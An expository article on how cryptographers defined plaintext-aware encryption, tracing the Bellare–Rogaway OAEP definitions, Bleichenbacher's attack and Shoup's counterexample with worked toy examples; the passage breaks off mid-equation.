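# Plaintext awareness: how cryptographers tried to define an adversary knowing what it produces

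## Encryption, decryption attacks and what it means to extract knowledge

A public-key encryption scheme is plaintext-aware if nobody can produce a valid ciphertext (the scrambled string that encryption makes) without knowing the plaintext, the message inside. Cryptographers came up with the idea in the mid-1990s as a promising way to prove that a scheme is secure against attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted. The informal definition has barely changed since then, but the formal ones have changed several times. In *Security Models and Proof Strategies for Plaintext-Aware Encryption*, Birkett and Dent (2013) trace the difficulty to the word "knows", because an attacker in cryptography is an algorithm, and it is not obvious what it means for an algorithm to know something. People now ask a similar question about whether a language model that produces a text knows what the text contains.

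### Public-key encryption

A public-key encryption scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation outputs a public key and a matching secret key. Encryption takes the public key and a message and outputs a ciphertext. It normally uses random bits, which cryptographers call coins, so that encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts. Decryption takes the secret key and a string, and outputs either a message or an error symbol meaning that the string is invalid. Decryption needs the error symbol because, as Birkett's *On Plaintext-Aware Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (2010) defines it, the strings an attacker may submit can include some that encryption never produces.

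RSA in its simplest, unpadded form uses no coins. The public key is a modulus N and an exponent e, and the encryption of a message m is the remainder of m^e on division by N. For example, if N = 55 and e = 3, the message 8 encrypts to 17, because 8^3 = 512 leaves remainder 17 on division by 55. The holder of the secret exponent (here 27) can turn 17 back into 8.

Now suppose someone writes down the number 17 without encrypting a message. It is still a valid ciphertext, because every number from 0 to 54 is the cube of some number modulo 55, and it decrypts to 8 as before. With a modulus this small, the writer could recover the 8 by factoring 55 and working out the secret exponent. But RSA's security rests on the assumption that nobody can feasibly do this when the modulus is hundreds of digits long. Under that assumption, someone can write down a valid ciphertext without knowing what it decrypts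 to, so unpadded RSA is not plaintext aware.

### Secrecy as a game

Cryptographers define secrecy through games between a challenger, who holds the secret key, and an attacker, who has only the public one. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. ("Efficient" means running in polynomial time. "Noticeably" excludes any advantage that shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/k as the security parameter k, roughly the key length, grows.)

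The least demanding goal is one-wayness. The challenger encrypts a random message, and the attacker wins by recovering the whole of it. A scheme could leak half of every message and still pass. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali asked for much more with the notion now called IND-CPA, for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. In the form that Dent (2006), in *The Cramer-Shoup Encryption Scheme Is Plaintext Aware in the Standard Model*, uses, without the decryption oracle that comes in below, it runs like this:

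1. The challenger generates the keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts one of the two accordingly, and hands over the result, the challenge ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message is inside.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its winning probability and 1/2. Unpadded RSA fails this test because its encryption uses no randomness, so the attacker can encrypt both messages itself and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given.

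The stronger games add a decryption oracle, a service that decrypts whatever the attacker submits. In IND-CCA1, which Moni Naor and Moti Yung formalised, the attacker can use the oracle only before receiving the challenge. This is called the "lunchtime" attack because it resembles someone using an unattended machine who has to leave before the interesting message arrives. *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Rackoff and Simon, 1992) introduced IND-CCA2, in which the attacker can keep using the oracle after receiving the challenge, on anything except the challenge itself.

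Refusing to decrypt only the challenge protects very little if the scheme has exploitable structure. Suppose the challenge in the toy RSA scheme is 17. The attacker multiplies it by 2^3 = 8 to get 136, which reduces to 26 modulo 55. Since 26 is not the challenge, the oracle decrypts it and returns 16. The attacker halves this to get 8, the message in the challenge.

The step from 17 to 26 also violates non-malleability, a goal introduced by Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor. A scheme is non-malleable if an attacker who sees a ciphertext cannot make a different one whose message has a known relation to the first, such as being twice as large. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, worked out which of these goals imply which. IND-CCA2 implies all the others, including non-malleability. IND-CCA1 does not imply non-malleability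 even against an attacker with no decryption oracle. To show this, they turned an arbitrary IND-CCA1 scheme into a new one that encrypts a message and its bitwise complement (every 0 turned to 1 and the reverse) side by side, but decrypts only the first half. The new scheme is still IND-CCA1 secure, but swapping the two halves of a ciphertext gives a valid encryption of the complement. So IND-CCA2 became the standard to aim for.

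### Why an attacker's knowledge matters

The model assumes a service that decrypts everything except the one ciphertext the attacker cares about. Bellare and colleagues concede that this looks artificial if read literally, but in 1998 Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that ordinary web servers could unintentionally act as decryption oracles.

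The RSA standard of the time, PKCS #1, did pad messages. Before encryption, the sender put the message into a block that began with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte, and then the data. A server that decrypted a string and found the wrong format sent back an error. That error reveals one bit of information about the decryption, which is enough for an attack. The attacker takes an intercepted ciphertext c and multiplies it by s^e for various numbers s, as in the step from 17 to 26. Most of the products cause an error. When one does not, the attacker learns that the hidden message times s, reduced modulo N, starts with 00 02, which confines it to a narrow range. Each success rules out more candidates, until one message remains. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million chosen ciphertexts (2^20) would typically be enough. Tests with 512-bit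 and 1024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. SSL 3.0, then the protocol for secure web connections, was open to the attack, and of three SSL servers that Hal Finney checked, only one leaked no information.

In this attack, the attacker cannot predict whether each string it sends is valid. If it could, it would learn nothing from the server's replies. Bleichenbacher called the attack a strong argument for plaintext-aware encryption and pointed to version 2 of the standard, which adopted OAEP, a scheme designed with that property in mind.

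The general argument goes as follows. Suppose some attacker A wins a chosen-ciphertext game against a plaintext-aware scheme. Build a second attacker that runs A as a subroutine. When A asks for a decryption, the second attacker has no oracle to consult, but A supposedly knows the answer already, and whoever is running A should be able to get that answer out of it. Rackoff and Simon, describing earlier work that had senders prove they knew their messages, write that such an attacker can be "interrogated" to answer its own requests. The second attacker passes the answers back, A carries on as if the oracle were real, and between them they win the IND-CPA game. So if the scheme is IND-CPA secure, A cannot exist. (If A tries an invalid string, what it has to know is that the string is invalid.)

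The extractor must answer decryption queries correctly almost every time. If it has probability δ of error on each of q queries, the simulation of decryption can fail with probability up to qδ, so an extractor that works only half the time is no use here.

Much of the later history concerns a gap in this argument. In the IND-CCA2 game, A receives a challenge ciphertext that it did not create and may use it to build others. Plaintext awareness that covers only attackers who are given no ciphertexts raises IND-CPA security to IND-CCA1 but, as Dent stresses, no further.

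### Knowing as being able to output

We need to define what it means for somebody to get the answer out of A. Cryptographers already had a model for this in proofs of knowledge, protocols in which a prover convinces a verifier that the prover knows some secret. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) credit Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff with the underlying idea that a machine knows a value if it "can be modified" so that it outputs the value. The modified machine must still be efficient. For proofs of knowledge, the modification is a separate algorithm, the knowledge extractor, which runs the prover and computes the value from its replies.

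In one simple protocol, a prover claims to know a square root w of a public number x, modulo some large N. It picks a random r and sends y = r^2. The verifier then asks at random for either r or rw, and checks that the answer's square is y or xy, respectively. A real verifier can ask for only one of these per round, and learns nothing about w. The extractor in Lindell's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* asks for r, rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent y, and asks for rw. Dividing the second answer by the first gives w. A prover that can answer both requests therefore knows the root in the sense of the definition, however its program works.

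Lindell also explains why the extractor has to work from the machine itself. If a machine counted as knowing a value whenever any machine at all could output it, every machine would know every fixed secret, because for each secret there is a program with that secret written into its code.

Birkett and Dent give an example that marks the boundary. Fix a group in which discrete logarithms are hard, meaning that nobody can feasibly recover a random exponent x from g and g^x. A machine that receives g and g^x does not know x, since a modified version that printed x would solve the discrete logarithm problem. It does know g^(x+1), because a modified version need only multiply its two inputs. In numbers: modulo 23, with g = 2 and g^x = 13, the product is 26, which reduces to 3, and 3 is indeed 2^8. The exponent x is 7, which takes a search to find. (Here the search is trivial. In a group of cryptographic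 size it is hopeless.)

This is a broad notion of knowledge. The machine counts as knowing g^(x+1) even if its program halts without ever performing the multiplication. It knows whatever an efficient algorithm in its position could work out, even if the value never appears in memory and nothing in the machine resembles belief.

The same test applies to the ciphertext 17, if we imagine a modulus of realistic size. An algorithm that picked 8 and cubed it knows the plaintext, because a small change to its code would make it print the 8 as well. If an algorithm instead picked 17 at random from the possible ciphertexts, a modified version that printed the plaintext would have to invert RSA on a random number, so the algorithm doesn't know the plaintext. Both algorithms output the same ciphertext, so we can only tell whether an algorithm knows the plaintext by looking at how it produced the ciphertext.

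### What the extractor must receive

Later definitions use the term "ciphertext creator" for the algorithm that outputs ciphertexts, by whatever method, and "plaintext extractor" for the algorithm that must decrypt them without the secret key. Dent points out that a scheme cannot be secure if it meets the obvious definition, which requires every creator to have an extractor that outputs the message when given the ciphertext. One possible creator picks a random message and encrypts it honestly. Its extractor recovers the message from the ciphertext and the public key, both of which any eavesdropper has. Bellare and colleagues describe such an extractor as "essentially a decryption box". The eavesdropper can run it on anyone's encryption of a random message, so the scheme is not even one-way.

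Rewinding does not help here. The extractor for square roots worked because it could ask the prover a second question, but a ciphertext is a single string sent without interaction. In some earlier designs, senders did prove interactively that they knew their messages, but ordinary encrypted mail does not allow this. Rackoff and Simon note that removing the interaction creates another problem, because someone who has only received a written proof of knowledge can pass it on as their own.

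So the extractor needs extra information about how the creator made the ciphertext. That information can't include the secret key, because then every scheme would pass, even unpadded RSA. It must also be available to the second attacker in the argument above, which in practice means that whoever runs A can see it. Birkett pictures the extractor as watching over the creator's shoulder, and the definitions differ in what it can see. In the 2004 standard-model definition, it sees the creator's random coins, so it can retrace every step the creator took. A 2003 definition uses a key that the sender registers beforehand. The first definitions, from 1994 and 1998, let the extractor see the creator's queries to a random oracle.

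A hash function is a public algorithm that turns a string of any length into a short, scrambled-looking one. A random oracle is an idealised hash function. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed designing protocols as though the hash function were perfectly random. In this model, every output bit for a new input is an independent fair coin flip, a repeated input gets the same output, and everyone, including attackers, can learn a value only by asking the oracle for it. The designer proves the protocol secure in that setting and then substitutes a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledge that the substitution is a heuristic. A real hash function has a short description and so cannot be random, and they say it is easy to contrive protocols that are secure with the oracle but fail with the actual function.

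Nobody can compute a hash value without querying the oracle, and the extractor can read the list of queries. The list helps only if creating a valid ciphertext requires queries that reveal something about the plaintext. The simpler of the two encryption schemes in the 1993 paper doesn't meet this condition. The sender picks a random r and sends f(r), where f is a function such as RSA that only the key holder can invert, along with the bitwise exclusive or of the message and the oracle's answer on r. Bellare and Rogaway prove that this scheme is IND-CPA secure in the random oracle model. But anyone can write down two random strings of the right lengths without querying the oracle, and they will decrypt to something, even though the extractor's list is empty.

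## The 1994 definition: reading a plaintext off the adversary's hash queries

To avoid the flaw in the simpler 1993 scheme, a designer has to make valid ciphertexts rare and ensure that nobody can find one without making an oracle query that reveals the message. The second scheme in the 1993 paper already does this by adding a third part to the ciphertext, the oracle's answer on r and the message together. Anyone who hasn't made that query can only guess the answer. The drawback is a longer ciphertext. If f works on k-bit strings, the ciphertext takes up k bits plus the lengths of the message and the extra hash.

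Practitioners cared about those extra bits. *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1995), first presented at Eurocrypt 1994, lists what they wanted: one computation of f to encrypt, one computation of its inverse to decrypt, and a ciphertext of exactly k bits carrying a message of nearly k bits. Padding schemes like the one in PKCS #1 met these conditions, but nobody had proved them secure. An attacker who can't recover the whole padded block might still recover the message inside it. Bellare and Rogaway wanted an equally compact padding with a proof of security.

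### The OAEP construction

Their construction, OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding), works with any trapdoor permutation f, meaning a one-to-one scrambling of k-bit strings that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. RSA is the usual choice, though it needs a small patch because its inputs are numbers below N, not all k-bit strings. OAEP uses two random oracles. G takes k0 bits and returns n + k1 bits, and H takes n + k1 bits and returns k0 bits. The message x has n = k − k0 − k1 bits. XOR (bitwise exclusive or) gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so XORing with the same string twice restores the original.

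To encrypt x, the sender does the following:

1. Pick a random string r of k0 bits.
2. Append k1 zeros to x and mask the result with G(r): s = (x followed by k1 zeros) XOR G(r).
3. Mask r with the hash of s: t = r XOR H(s).
4. Output y = f(s, t), with s and t joined into one k-bit string.

The receiver inverts f to get s and t, computes r = t XOR H(s), and then computes s XOR G(r). If the last k1 bits of the result are all zero, the first n bits are the message. Otherwise the receiver outputs the error symbol.

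For example, suppose n, k0 and k1 are all 4, the message is 1011, and the sender randomly picks r = 0110. If G(0110) = 11010010, then s = 10110000 XOR 11010010 = 01100010. If H(01100010) = 1001, then t = 0110 XOR 1001 = 1111, and the ciphertext is f(011000101111). The receiver recovers r as 1111 XOR 1001 = 0110, unmasks s to get 10110000, checks that it ends in four zeros, and returns 1011.

Suppose somebody uses 1110 for t and keeps the same s. The receiver computes r = 0111, and G(0111) is eight fresh random bits, independent of s. XORing them with s gives a string that ends in four zeros one time in 16. In the RSA version that Bellare and Rogaway sketch at the end of their paper, k0 and k1 are both 128, so the same attempt succeeds with probability 2^(-128).

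The paper also describes a basic version of the scheme, without the zeros. It still hides messages from an attacker who has only the public key, but it can't be plaintext aware. Every k-bit string decrypts to something, so anyone can write down a valid ciphertext without knowing the plaintext, as with the number 17 in unpadded RSA.

Plaintext awareness doesn't guarantee secrecy. A scheme that sends every message unencrypted is plaintext aware, since whoever produces the ciphertext knows the message. So Bellare and Rogaway prove separately that OAEP is IND-CPA secure if f is hard to invert. The intuition is that an attacker needs G(r), and therefore r, to learn anything about x. To get r from the ciphertext, it needs t and H(s), and therefore all of s. An attacker that has t and all of s has inverted f. The proof turns a successful attacker into an algorithm that inverts f by running the attacker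 and searching its oracle queries for an r and an s that together reproduce the ciphertext y. The proof of plaintext awareness uses the same search.

### What the definition requires

Let B be a ciphertext creator. It receives the encryption algorithm E, which contains the public key, queries G and H as it pleases, and outputs a string y. A transcript τ records each query B makes along with the answer, in one list for G and another for H. An algorithm K is a plaintext extractor for B, with time limit T and error ε, if it runs in at most T steps and

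Pr[ K(E, y, τ) ≠ D(y) ] ≤ ε,

where D is the true decryption algorithm, which has the secret key. The probability is over the choice of keys, the random functions G and H, and B's coins. If y is invalid, K has to output the error symbol.

K has the same public key and ciphertext as any eavesdropper, and its only advantage is the transcript. This avoids the "decryption box" problem, because an eavesdropper can't see the sender's queries. Bellare and Rogaway also want K to be universal, meaning that one algorithm works for every creator.

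K does not get B's coins. Bellare and Rogaway say they could have given K the coins, but their scheme meets the stronger definition without them, because the random string that matters, r, appears in the transcript anyway as a query to G. K can't query the oracles either. They say this makes no difference, since the oracles' answers to anything B didn't ask are random.

The definition depends entirely on the transcript of the adversary's hash queries. The objection that the oracle itself forces anyone who creates a ciphertext to disclose their inputs led to the 2003 definition. If an attacker can make quantum queries, there is no ordinary list of queries to copy.

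Bellare and Rogaway thought that plaintext awareness would be easy to define without random oracles, and wrote that they would "definitely" let K see the coins in such a definition. But in 2004, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues wrote in *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* that a definition of this kind makes sense only in the random oracle model, because only that model lets one store the list of queries and answers. A standard-model definition appeared that same year.

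### How the extractor finds the message

The extractor for OAEP takes each s from the list of H queries together with each r from the list of G queries, and checks whether the pair could have produced y:

1. Compute t = r XOR H(s), reading H(s) from the transcript.
2. Compute f(s, t) and compare it with y.
3. If they are equal, and s XOR G(r) ends in k1 zeros, output the first n bits of s XOR G(r).

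If no pair passes, K outputs the error symbol.

K only has to run f forwards on candidates that the creator supplied, which anyone with the public key can do. It never has to invert f. Because f is one-to-one, only one combination of s and t gives y, so a match can't be a coincidence. In the toy run, an honest sender leaves 0110 on one list and 01100010 on the other. K recomputes t = 1111, checks that f gives the right ciphertext, and reads off 1011.

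This also works on creators that never choose a message. Suppose a creator picks r and queries G(r). It builds s by filling in the first n bits at random and copying the last k1 bits from G(r). It then queries H(s), sets t = r XOR H(s) and outputs f(s, t). This ciphertext is valid because the copied bits cancel in s XOR G(r), leaving the required zeros. The message is the first n bits of s XOR G(r). The creator may never have computed it, but knows it in the sense that it has both strings and can easily XOR them.

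When K outputs a message, it is the correct one. So K can err only by rejecting a valid ciphertext, which can happen only if the creator produced that ciphertext without making both of the relevant queries. Any k-bit string y, however the creator obtained it, determines values s, t and r through the decryption steps.

Suppose the creator never queried G on this r. Then G(r) is random and independent of s, so s XOR G(r) ends in k1 zeros with probability 2^(-k1). K rejects y, and the real decryption algorithm almost always does too.

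Suppose instead that the creator never queried H on this s. Then H(s) is random, so r = t XOR H(s) is random too. Each query the creator made to G had probability 2^(-k0) of being r, so if it made q_gen queries, the chance that one of them was r is at most q_gen·2^(-k0). If none of them was, this is the earlier case of an unqueried r, where the zeros almost never appear.

Adding the two probabilities gives the error bound in Bellare and Rogaway's theorem, q_gen·2^(-k0) + 2^(-k1). The proof assumes nothing about f except that it is a permutation, so even a creator that could invert f would be no better at producing valid ciphertexts without the queries. In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup (2001) criticizes what people had concluded from the 1994 paper but accepts this proof as valid.

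### An extractor that nobody could run

The theorem also bounds the extractor's running time. Most of that time goes to evaluating f once for every pair of queries, or q_gen·q_hash times, where q_hash is the number of queries to H.

If k0 = k1 = 128 and the creator makes as many as 2^60 queries (about 10^18) to each oracle, the error is about 2^(-68), or one in 3 × 10^20. Summed over 2^20 decryption queries, roughly the number Bleichenbacher's attack needs, the error is about 2^(-48), which is still small enough for the chosen-ciphertext argument.

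But the extractor needs 2^120 evaluations of f. At a trillion per second, this would take about three million times the age of the universe. So nobody could run the extractor, and it's not obvious that we should say the creator "knows" a plaintext that takes this long to extract.

An efficient creator makes polynomially many queries, and the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, so K is efficient in the asymptotic sense. But Bellare and Rogaway also wanted bounds that would mean something for a particular key size, such as 512 bits, so their definition has an explicit time limit T. It doesn't specify how large T may be, so whether a creator knows its plaintext depends on how much time we give the extractor.

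If the extractor is allowed 2^120 steps, the definition excludes almost nothing for ordinary keys. Pointcheval (2002), in *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA*, puts the effort of factoring a 1024-bit modulus at a bit more than 2^70. The extractor could therefore ignore the transcript, factor N, compute the secret exponent and decrypt y. It could do the same for unpadded RSA, so by this standard someone who picks a random number as a ciphertext would count as knowing its decryption. For the definition to separate OAEP from unpadded RSA, T has to be well below the number of steps needed to break f.

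The same problem affects security proofs. In the chosen-ciphertext argument, the extractor's running time is added to that of the second attacker, which has no decryption oracle. If this attacker takes 2^120 steps, we learn nothing unless f can withstand an attack of that size. Pointcheval criticises a later proof for OAEP with RSA for the same reason, since its running time is also quadratic in the number of oracle queries. He estimates that the proof is meaningful only if inverting RSA takes much more than 2^150 steps, which requires a modulus of more than 4096 bits.

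The extractor, at least, can avoid the quadratic running time. Shoup writes that OAEP's extractor "apparently requires" time proportional to the product of the two query counts, and this is true of the procedure as Bellare and Rogaway wrote it. But K can check the zeros before it evaluates f, because a pair can pass only if s and G(r) have the same last k1 bits. So K can sort both lists by those bits and compute f only for pairs that match. With 2^60 random answers from G, the chance that any two share their last 128 bits is about 2^(-9), so normally each s matches at most one r. That leaves at most about 2^60 evaluations of f, plus the sorting. This is still an enormous computation, but it is on the scale of what the creator did.

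The creator is the same in both calculations. The definition requires only that a fast enough extractor exist, and one did, even though the published one was slow. So a slow extractor puts an upper limit on how hard it is to get the plaintext out of the creator, but can't show that the creator doesn't know the plaintext. To show that, we would need an argument that no fast extractor is possible, like the one for unpadded RSA, where any extractor would have to invert RSA on a random number.

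Bellare and Rogaway asked for a scheme whose extractor takes time linear in the number of queries. Shoup's variant, OAEP+, has such an extractor. It replaces the zeros with the answer of a third oracle on r and the message x, much as the longer scheme of 1993 did. Each query to this oracle contains both r and x, so the extractor has one candidate per query and does not have to try pairs. The part of the OAEP+ proof that turns an attacker into an inverter for f still takes quadratic time. *An OAEP Variant With a Tight Security Proof* (Jonsson, 2002) brought that part down to linear time by using a block cipher such as AES in the last step of the padding.

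### What the paper claimed without proof

The abstract of the 1994 paper describes the scheme as "non-malleable and secure against chosen-ciphertext attack", but the paper states neither property as a theorem. Bellare and Rogaway write that they can show that plaintext awareness implies both in the random oracle model, but they omit the proofs. They write that "the intuition is quite clear", because a decryption oracle doesn't help an attacker that already knows the plaintext of every ciphertext it might submit.

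They also don't specify which chosen-ciphertext attack they mean, as Shoup points out. For IND-CCA1, where all decryption queries come before the challenge, the intuition can be made into a proof. K answers the attacker's first decryption query from the transcript so far. The attacker and K together can then be treated as a single creator whose output is the second query, which K also answers, and so on for later queries. It helps that K has no access to the oracles, because its answers add no new queries to the transcript. When the attacker asks for its challenge, it has learned nothing from decryption that it couldn't have computed itself, so IND-CPA security is enough to complete the proof.

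The 1994 definition does not imply IND-CCA2 or non-malleability, because its adversary never sees a ciphertext that someone else made. Fujisaki and colleagues note that later papers call the property "weak plaintext-awareness" for this reason.

Bellare and Rogaway also left open whether plaintext-aware encryption is possible in the standard model, without random oracles, under a standard complexity assumption. The OAEP proof does not show how to achieve this. If G and H are ordinary hash functions, the creator can compute them with its own code, so the extractor has no list of queries to read.

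## The 1998 correction and the missing security proof for OAEP

In the 1994 definition, the ciphertext creator sees no one else's ciphertexts, but a real attacker can intercept them, and an attacker in the IND-CCA2 game always holds the challenge ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues changed the definition in 1998 to cover such attackers. They called the change "small but important" and wrote that it let them substantiate the 1994 claim that plaintext awareness implies chosen-ciphertext security.

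### An encryption oracle with hidden queries

In the 1998 definition, the creator B gets one more oracle, which encrypts any message B sends it. A list C records the ciphertexts that come back. The extractor K receives the public key pk, the transcript τ of B's own hash queries, the list C, and B's output y. For every B it has to satisfy

Pr[ K(pk, τ, C, y) = D(y) ] ≥ λ,

where 1 − λ is negligible. B may not output a ciphertext from C, because then it could defeat any extractor by repeating something it had received.

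The new oracle lets B obtain ciphertexts without exposing to K the queries used to make them. B has the public key and can encrypt for itself, but encrypting with OAEP takes one query to G and one to H. B's own queries are recorded in τ, which K can read, while the oracle's are not. K also isn't given the messages B sent to the oracle. In the 4-bit example with message 1011 and random string 0110, if B gets the encryption from the oracle, K has only the ciphertext f(011000101111) and two empty query lists, which is all that an eavesdropper would have.

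The definition requires that people know the plaintext of any new ciphertext they make, even after seeing other people's ciphertexts. Bellare and colleagues write that someone who learns a ciphertext without its plaintext should still be unable to produce a different one "whose plaintext you know". They evidently left out a "not", since anyone can encrypt a message of their own.

The 1998 definition also includes IND-CPA security as a condition, so a scheme that sends its messages unencrypted no longer qualifies.

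### Why this definition implies IND-CCA2

The proof by Bellare and colleagues follows the general argument for plaintext awareness. An attacker A′ in the IND-CPA game runs the IND-CCA2 attacker A and uses K to answer A's q decryption queries. A′ keeps a list of A's hash queries for K to read. After receiving its challenge and passing it to A, A′ also gives K a list C containing only the challenge.

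K is guaranteed to work only on ciphertexts from a creator as defined, and A isn't one because it uses a decryption oracle. The proof therefore uses q creators, one for each of A's decryption queries. Creator B_i runs A, answers the first i − 1 queries with K, and outputs the i-th query as its ciphertext. For queries that A makes before the challenge, this is the same argument used to derive IND-CCA1 security from the 1994 definition.

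For later queries, B_i has to give A a challenge, so it picks one of A's two messages by a coin flip and sends it to the encryption oracle. If B_i encrypted the message itself, its hash queries would appear in τ, and A′ has no such queries to give K. The proof needs only this one call to the encryption oracle, but the 1994 definition doesn't include that oracle.

K's q answers include an error with probability at most q(1 − λ). Bellare and colleagues measure advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, as twice the distance from 1/2, which doubles the loss:

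advantage of A′ ≥ advantage of A − 2q(1 − λ).

A′ takes as long to run as A plus q runs of K. If A has a non-negligible advantage, so does A′, which contradicts IND-CPA security. The scheme is therefore IND-CCA2 secure, which implies that it is non-malleable.

With a half-reliable extractor (λ = 0.5), the loss would be q, which is at least as large as any possible advantage. If an attacker makes a million queries and has an advantage of 0.01, K must fail on fewer than one in 200 million ciphertexts for the inequality to guarantee A′ any advantage. Running the extractor several times and taking the most common answer might not help, because it could fail on the same ciphertexts every time.

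### A secure scheme that fails the definition

The converse is false. Bellare and colleagues take any IND-CCA2 scheme and change only its key generation. The new algorithm picks a random message b, encrypts it, and adds the resulting ciphertext a to the public key and b to the secret key. Encryption and decryption ignore a and b.

The new scheme is still IND-CCA2 secure. An attacker on the old scheme could choose its own *b* and encrypt it, so publishing the ciphertext *a* doesn't help an attacker.

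But now consider a creator that copies a out of the public key and outputs it. It makes no hash queries and no encryption queries, so K has only the public key and a. If K could still find b, anyone could use it to break IND-CPA security, as follows. Pick two random messages and receive a challenge that encrypts one of them. Put the challenge into the public key in place of a, run K on it, and see which message comes out. So no extractor works for this creator, and the scheme isn't plaintext aware. (It fares differently under the 2004 definition.)

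The modified scheme is as secure for its users as the original. The only change is that a valid ciphertext whose plaintext only the key holder knows is now public. Plaintext awareness is therefore more than IND-CCA2 security requires.

Bellare and colleagues also remark that no IND-CPA scheme can meet their definition without random oracles, because the extractor K could then decrypt ciphertexts without the secret key. They add that attaching a standard non-interactive proof of knowledge to each ciphertext doesn't get around this. The extractor for such a proof works because it may choose the public random string that sender and receiver share, whereas the extractor in the 1998 definition must use the public key it is given. They left open whether there is a version of the definition that can be achieved in the standard model.

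### The missing step for OAEP

The 1998 paper briefly surveys the schemes known at the time and lists the 1993 scheme and OAEP as plaintext aware, but it gives no new proof for OAEP. By 2000, OAEP with RSA was in version 2 of PKCS #1 and in the IEEE's P1363 standard, and most people believed it was provably IND-CCA2 secure if RSA is hard to invert.

In November 2000, Shoup pointed out that nobody had proved OAEP to be IND-CCA2 secure. The 1994 paper proves that OAEP meets the 1994 definition, and the 1998 paper proves that the 1998 definition implies IND-CCA2. Connecting these results requires a proof either that OAEP meets the 1998 definition or that the 1994 definition implies IND-CCA2, and neither paper contains one.

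Reusing the 1994 extractor does not repair the proof. Let r\*, s\* and t\* be the values inside the challenge. The encryption oracle queried G at r\* and H at s\*, and neither query is on the attacker's lists. The extractor would work if it had these two queries and their answers. But the proof of secrecy uses the attacker to invert f on the challenge, and anyone who has r\*, s\* and H(s\*) can compute t\* and so invert f without the attacker.

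The extractor does not need s\*. If the attacker submits a ciphertext with s = s\* that isn't the challenge, then t differs from t\*, and so r differs from r\*. The required zeros then almost never appear, so the extractor can safely reject the ciphertext.

The remaining case is a ciphertext with a new s but the old r\*. The encryption oracle has already used G(r\*) to mask the challenge message, so G(r\*) is not a fresh random value. An attacker may be able to reuse this mask without learning its value.

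### Changing a message without knowing it

Shoup constructed a permutation for which this happens. Call a permutation f0 XOR-malleable if anyone who has f0(t) and a string δ can compute f0(t XOR δ) with noticeable probability, without knowing t. Suppose that such an f0 exists on k0-bit strings and is also hard to invert without a trapdoor. Define

f(s, t) = s followed by f0(t).

This f reveals s completely. It is still one-way, because inverting it means finding t from f0(t).

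Now use this f in OAEP. The attacker receives the challenge and does the following:

1. Read s\* directly from the challenge, along with f0(t\*).
2. Pick any nonzero n-bit string Δ, and let s be s\* with Δ XORed into its first n bits.
3. Query H at s\* and at s, and let δ = H(s\*) XOR H(s).
4. Use the malleability of f0 to compute f0(t\* XOR δ).
5. Submit s followed by f0(t\* XOR δ) to the decryption oracle.

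In the 4-bit example, let Δ = 0001 and suppose that H(01110010) = 0011. Then δ = 1001 XOR 0011 = 1010, and the values inside the two ciphertexts are these:

| | Challenge | Altered ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| s | 01100010 | 01110010 |
| H(s) | 1001 | 0011 |
| t | 1111 | 0101 |
| r = t XOR H(s) | 0110 | 0110 |
| s XOR G(r) | 10110000 | 10100000 |
| message | 1011 | 1010 |

The change to t cancels the change in H(s), so r and the mask G(r) stay the same. The last four bits are still zero, so the altered ciphertext is valid. The oracle returns 1010, and the attacker XORs it with 0001 to get 1011, the message in the challenge. The attacker never learned t or r and never queried G. Even without a decryption oracle, the attacker could turn a ciphertext into one for a related message, so the scheme is also malleable.

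The 1994 extractor rejects the altered ciphertext because the attacker's list of G queries is empty. No other extractor would work either, because everything it would receive under the 1998 definition is also available to an attacker with no decryption oracle. If an extractor could find 1010, that attacker could run it, XOR the result with Δ, and recover the challenge message, which would contradict IND-CPA security.

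The 1994 theorem is still true of this scheme, but this attacker starts from someone else's ciphertext. For six years, people treated a correct proof about creators working alone as a proof about attackers who hold a challenge ciphertext. The 1998 paper, which Bellare and Rogaway co-wrote, explains why the difference matters, yet it still included OAEP on its list. The informal idea that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without knowing the plaintext leaves out what the person had to start with, which probably made the mismatch easy to miss. Anyone relying on such a definition has to check that the ciphertext creator it describes gets everything the real adversary gets.

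### What the counterexample rules out

Shoup's attack needs a one-way trapdoor permutation that is XOR-malleable, and he couldn't prove that one exists. RSA comes close, but it is malleable under multiplication rather than XOR. Shoup observes that if OAEP combined r and H(s) by multiplication modulo N, a version of the attack would work with RSA as f0. It would be odd if a general proof for OAEP depended on the choice between XOR and multiplication.

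The formal result concerns an imaginary world in which everyone can query an oracle. The oracle turns a secret key into a public one, applies the public key's permutation, inverts the permutation for anyone who has the secret key, and performs the XOR shift. The permutations are otherwise random. Shoup proves that an attacker who makes m queries can invert one on k0-bit strings with probability at most about m²/2^k0. So in this world, XOR-malleable one-way trapdoor permutations exist, and OAEP is insecure with some one-way permutations.

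To prove security, cryptographers usually write an algorithm that inverts f by running the attacker and evaluating f, without looking inside either. Such a "black-box" proof works for every f and every attacker, so it would also have to work in Shoup's imaginary world, where its conclusion is false. Therefore, no black-box proof can derive the IND-CCA2 security of OAEP from the one-wayness of f alone. The arguments in the 1994 and 1998 papers are all black-box, so nobody could have fixed the proof by filling in details.

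The result does not give an attack on OAEP with RSA, because RSA doesn't reveal s and nobody has shown that it is XOR-malleable. The result also doesn't rule out proofs that assume more about f or use the algebra of RSA.

Shoup sketched one such proof, for RSA with exponent 3. Here (s, t) is the number s·2^k0 + t. If the extractor has s from the list of H queries, it can look for t by solving

(s·2^k0 + t)^3 = y modulo N,

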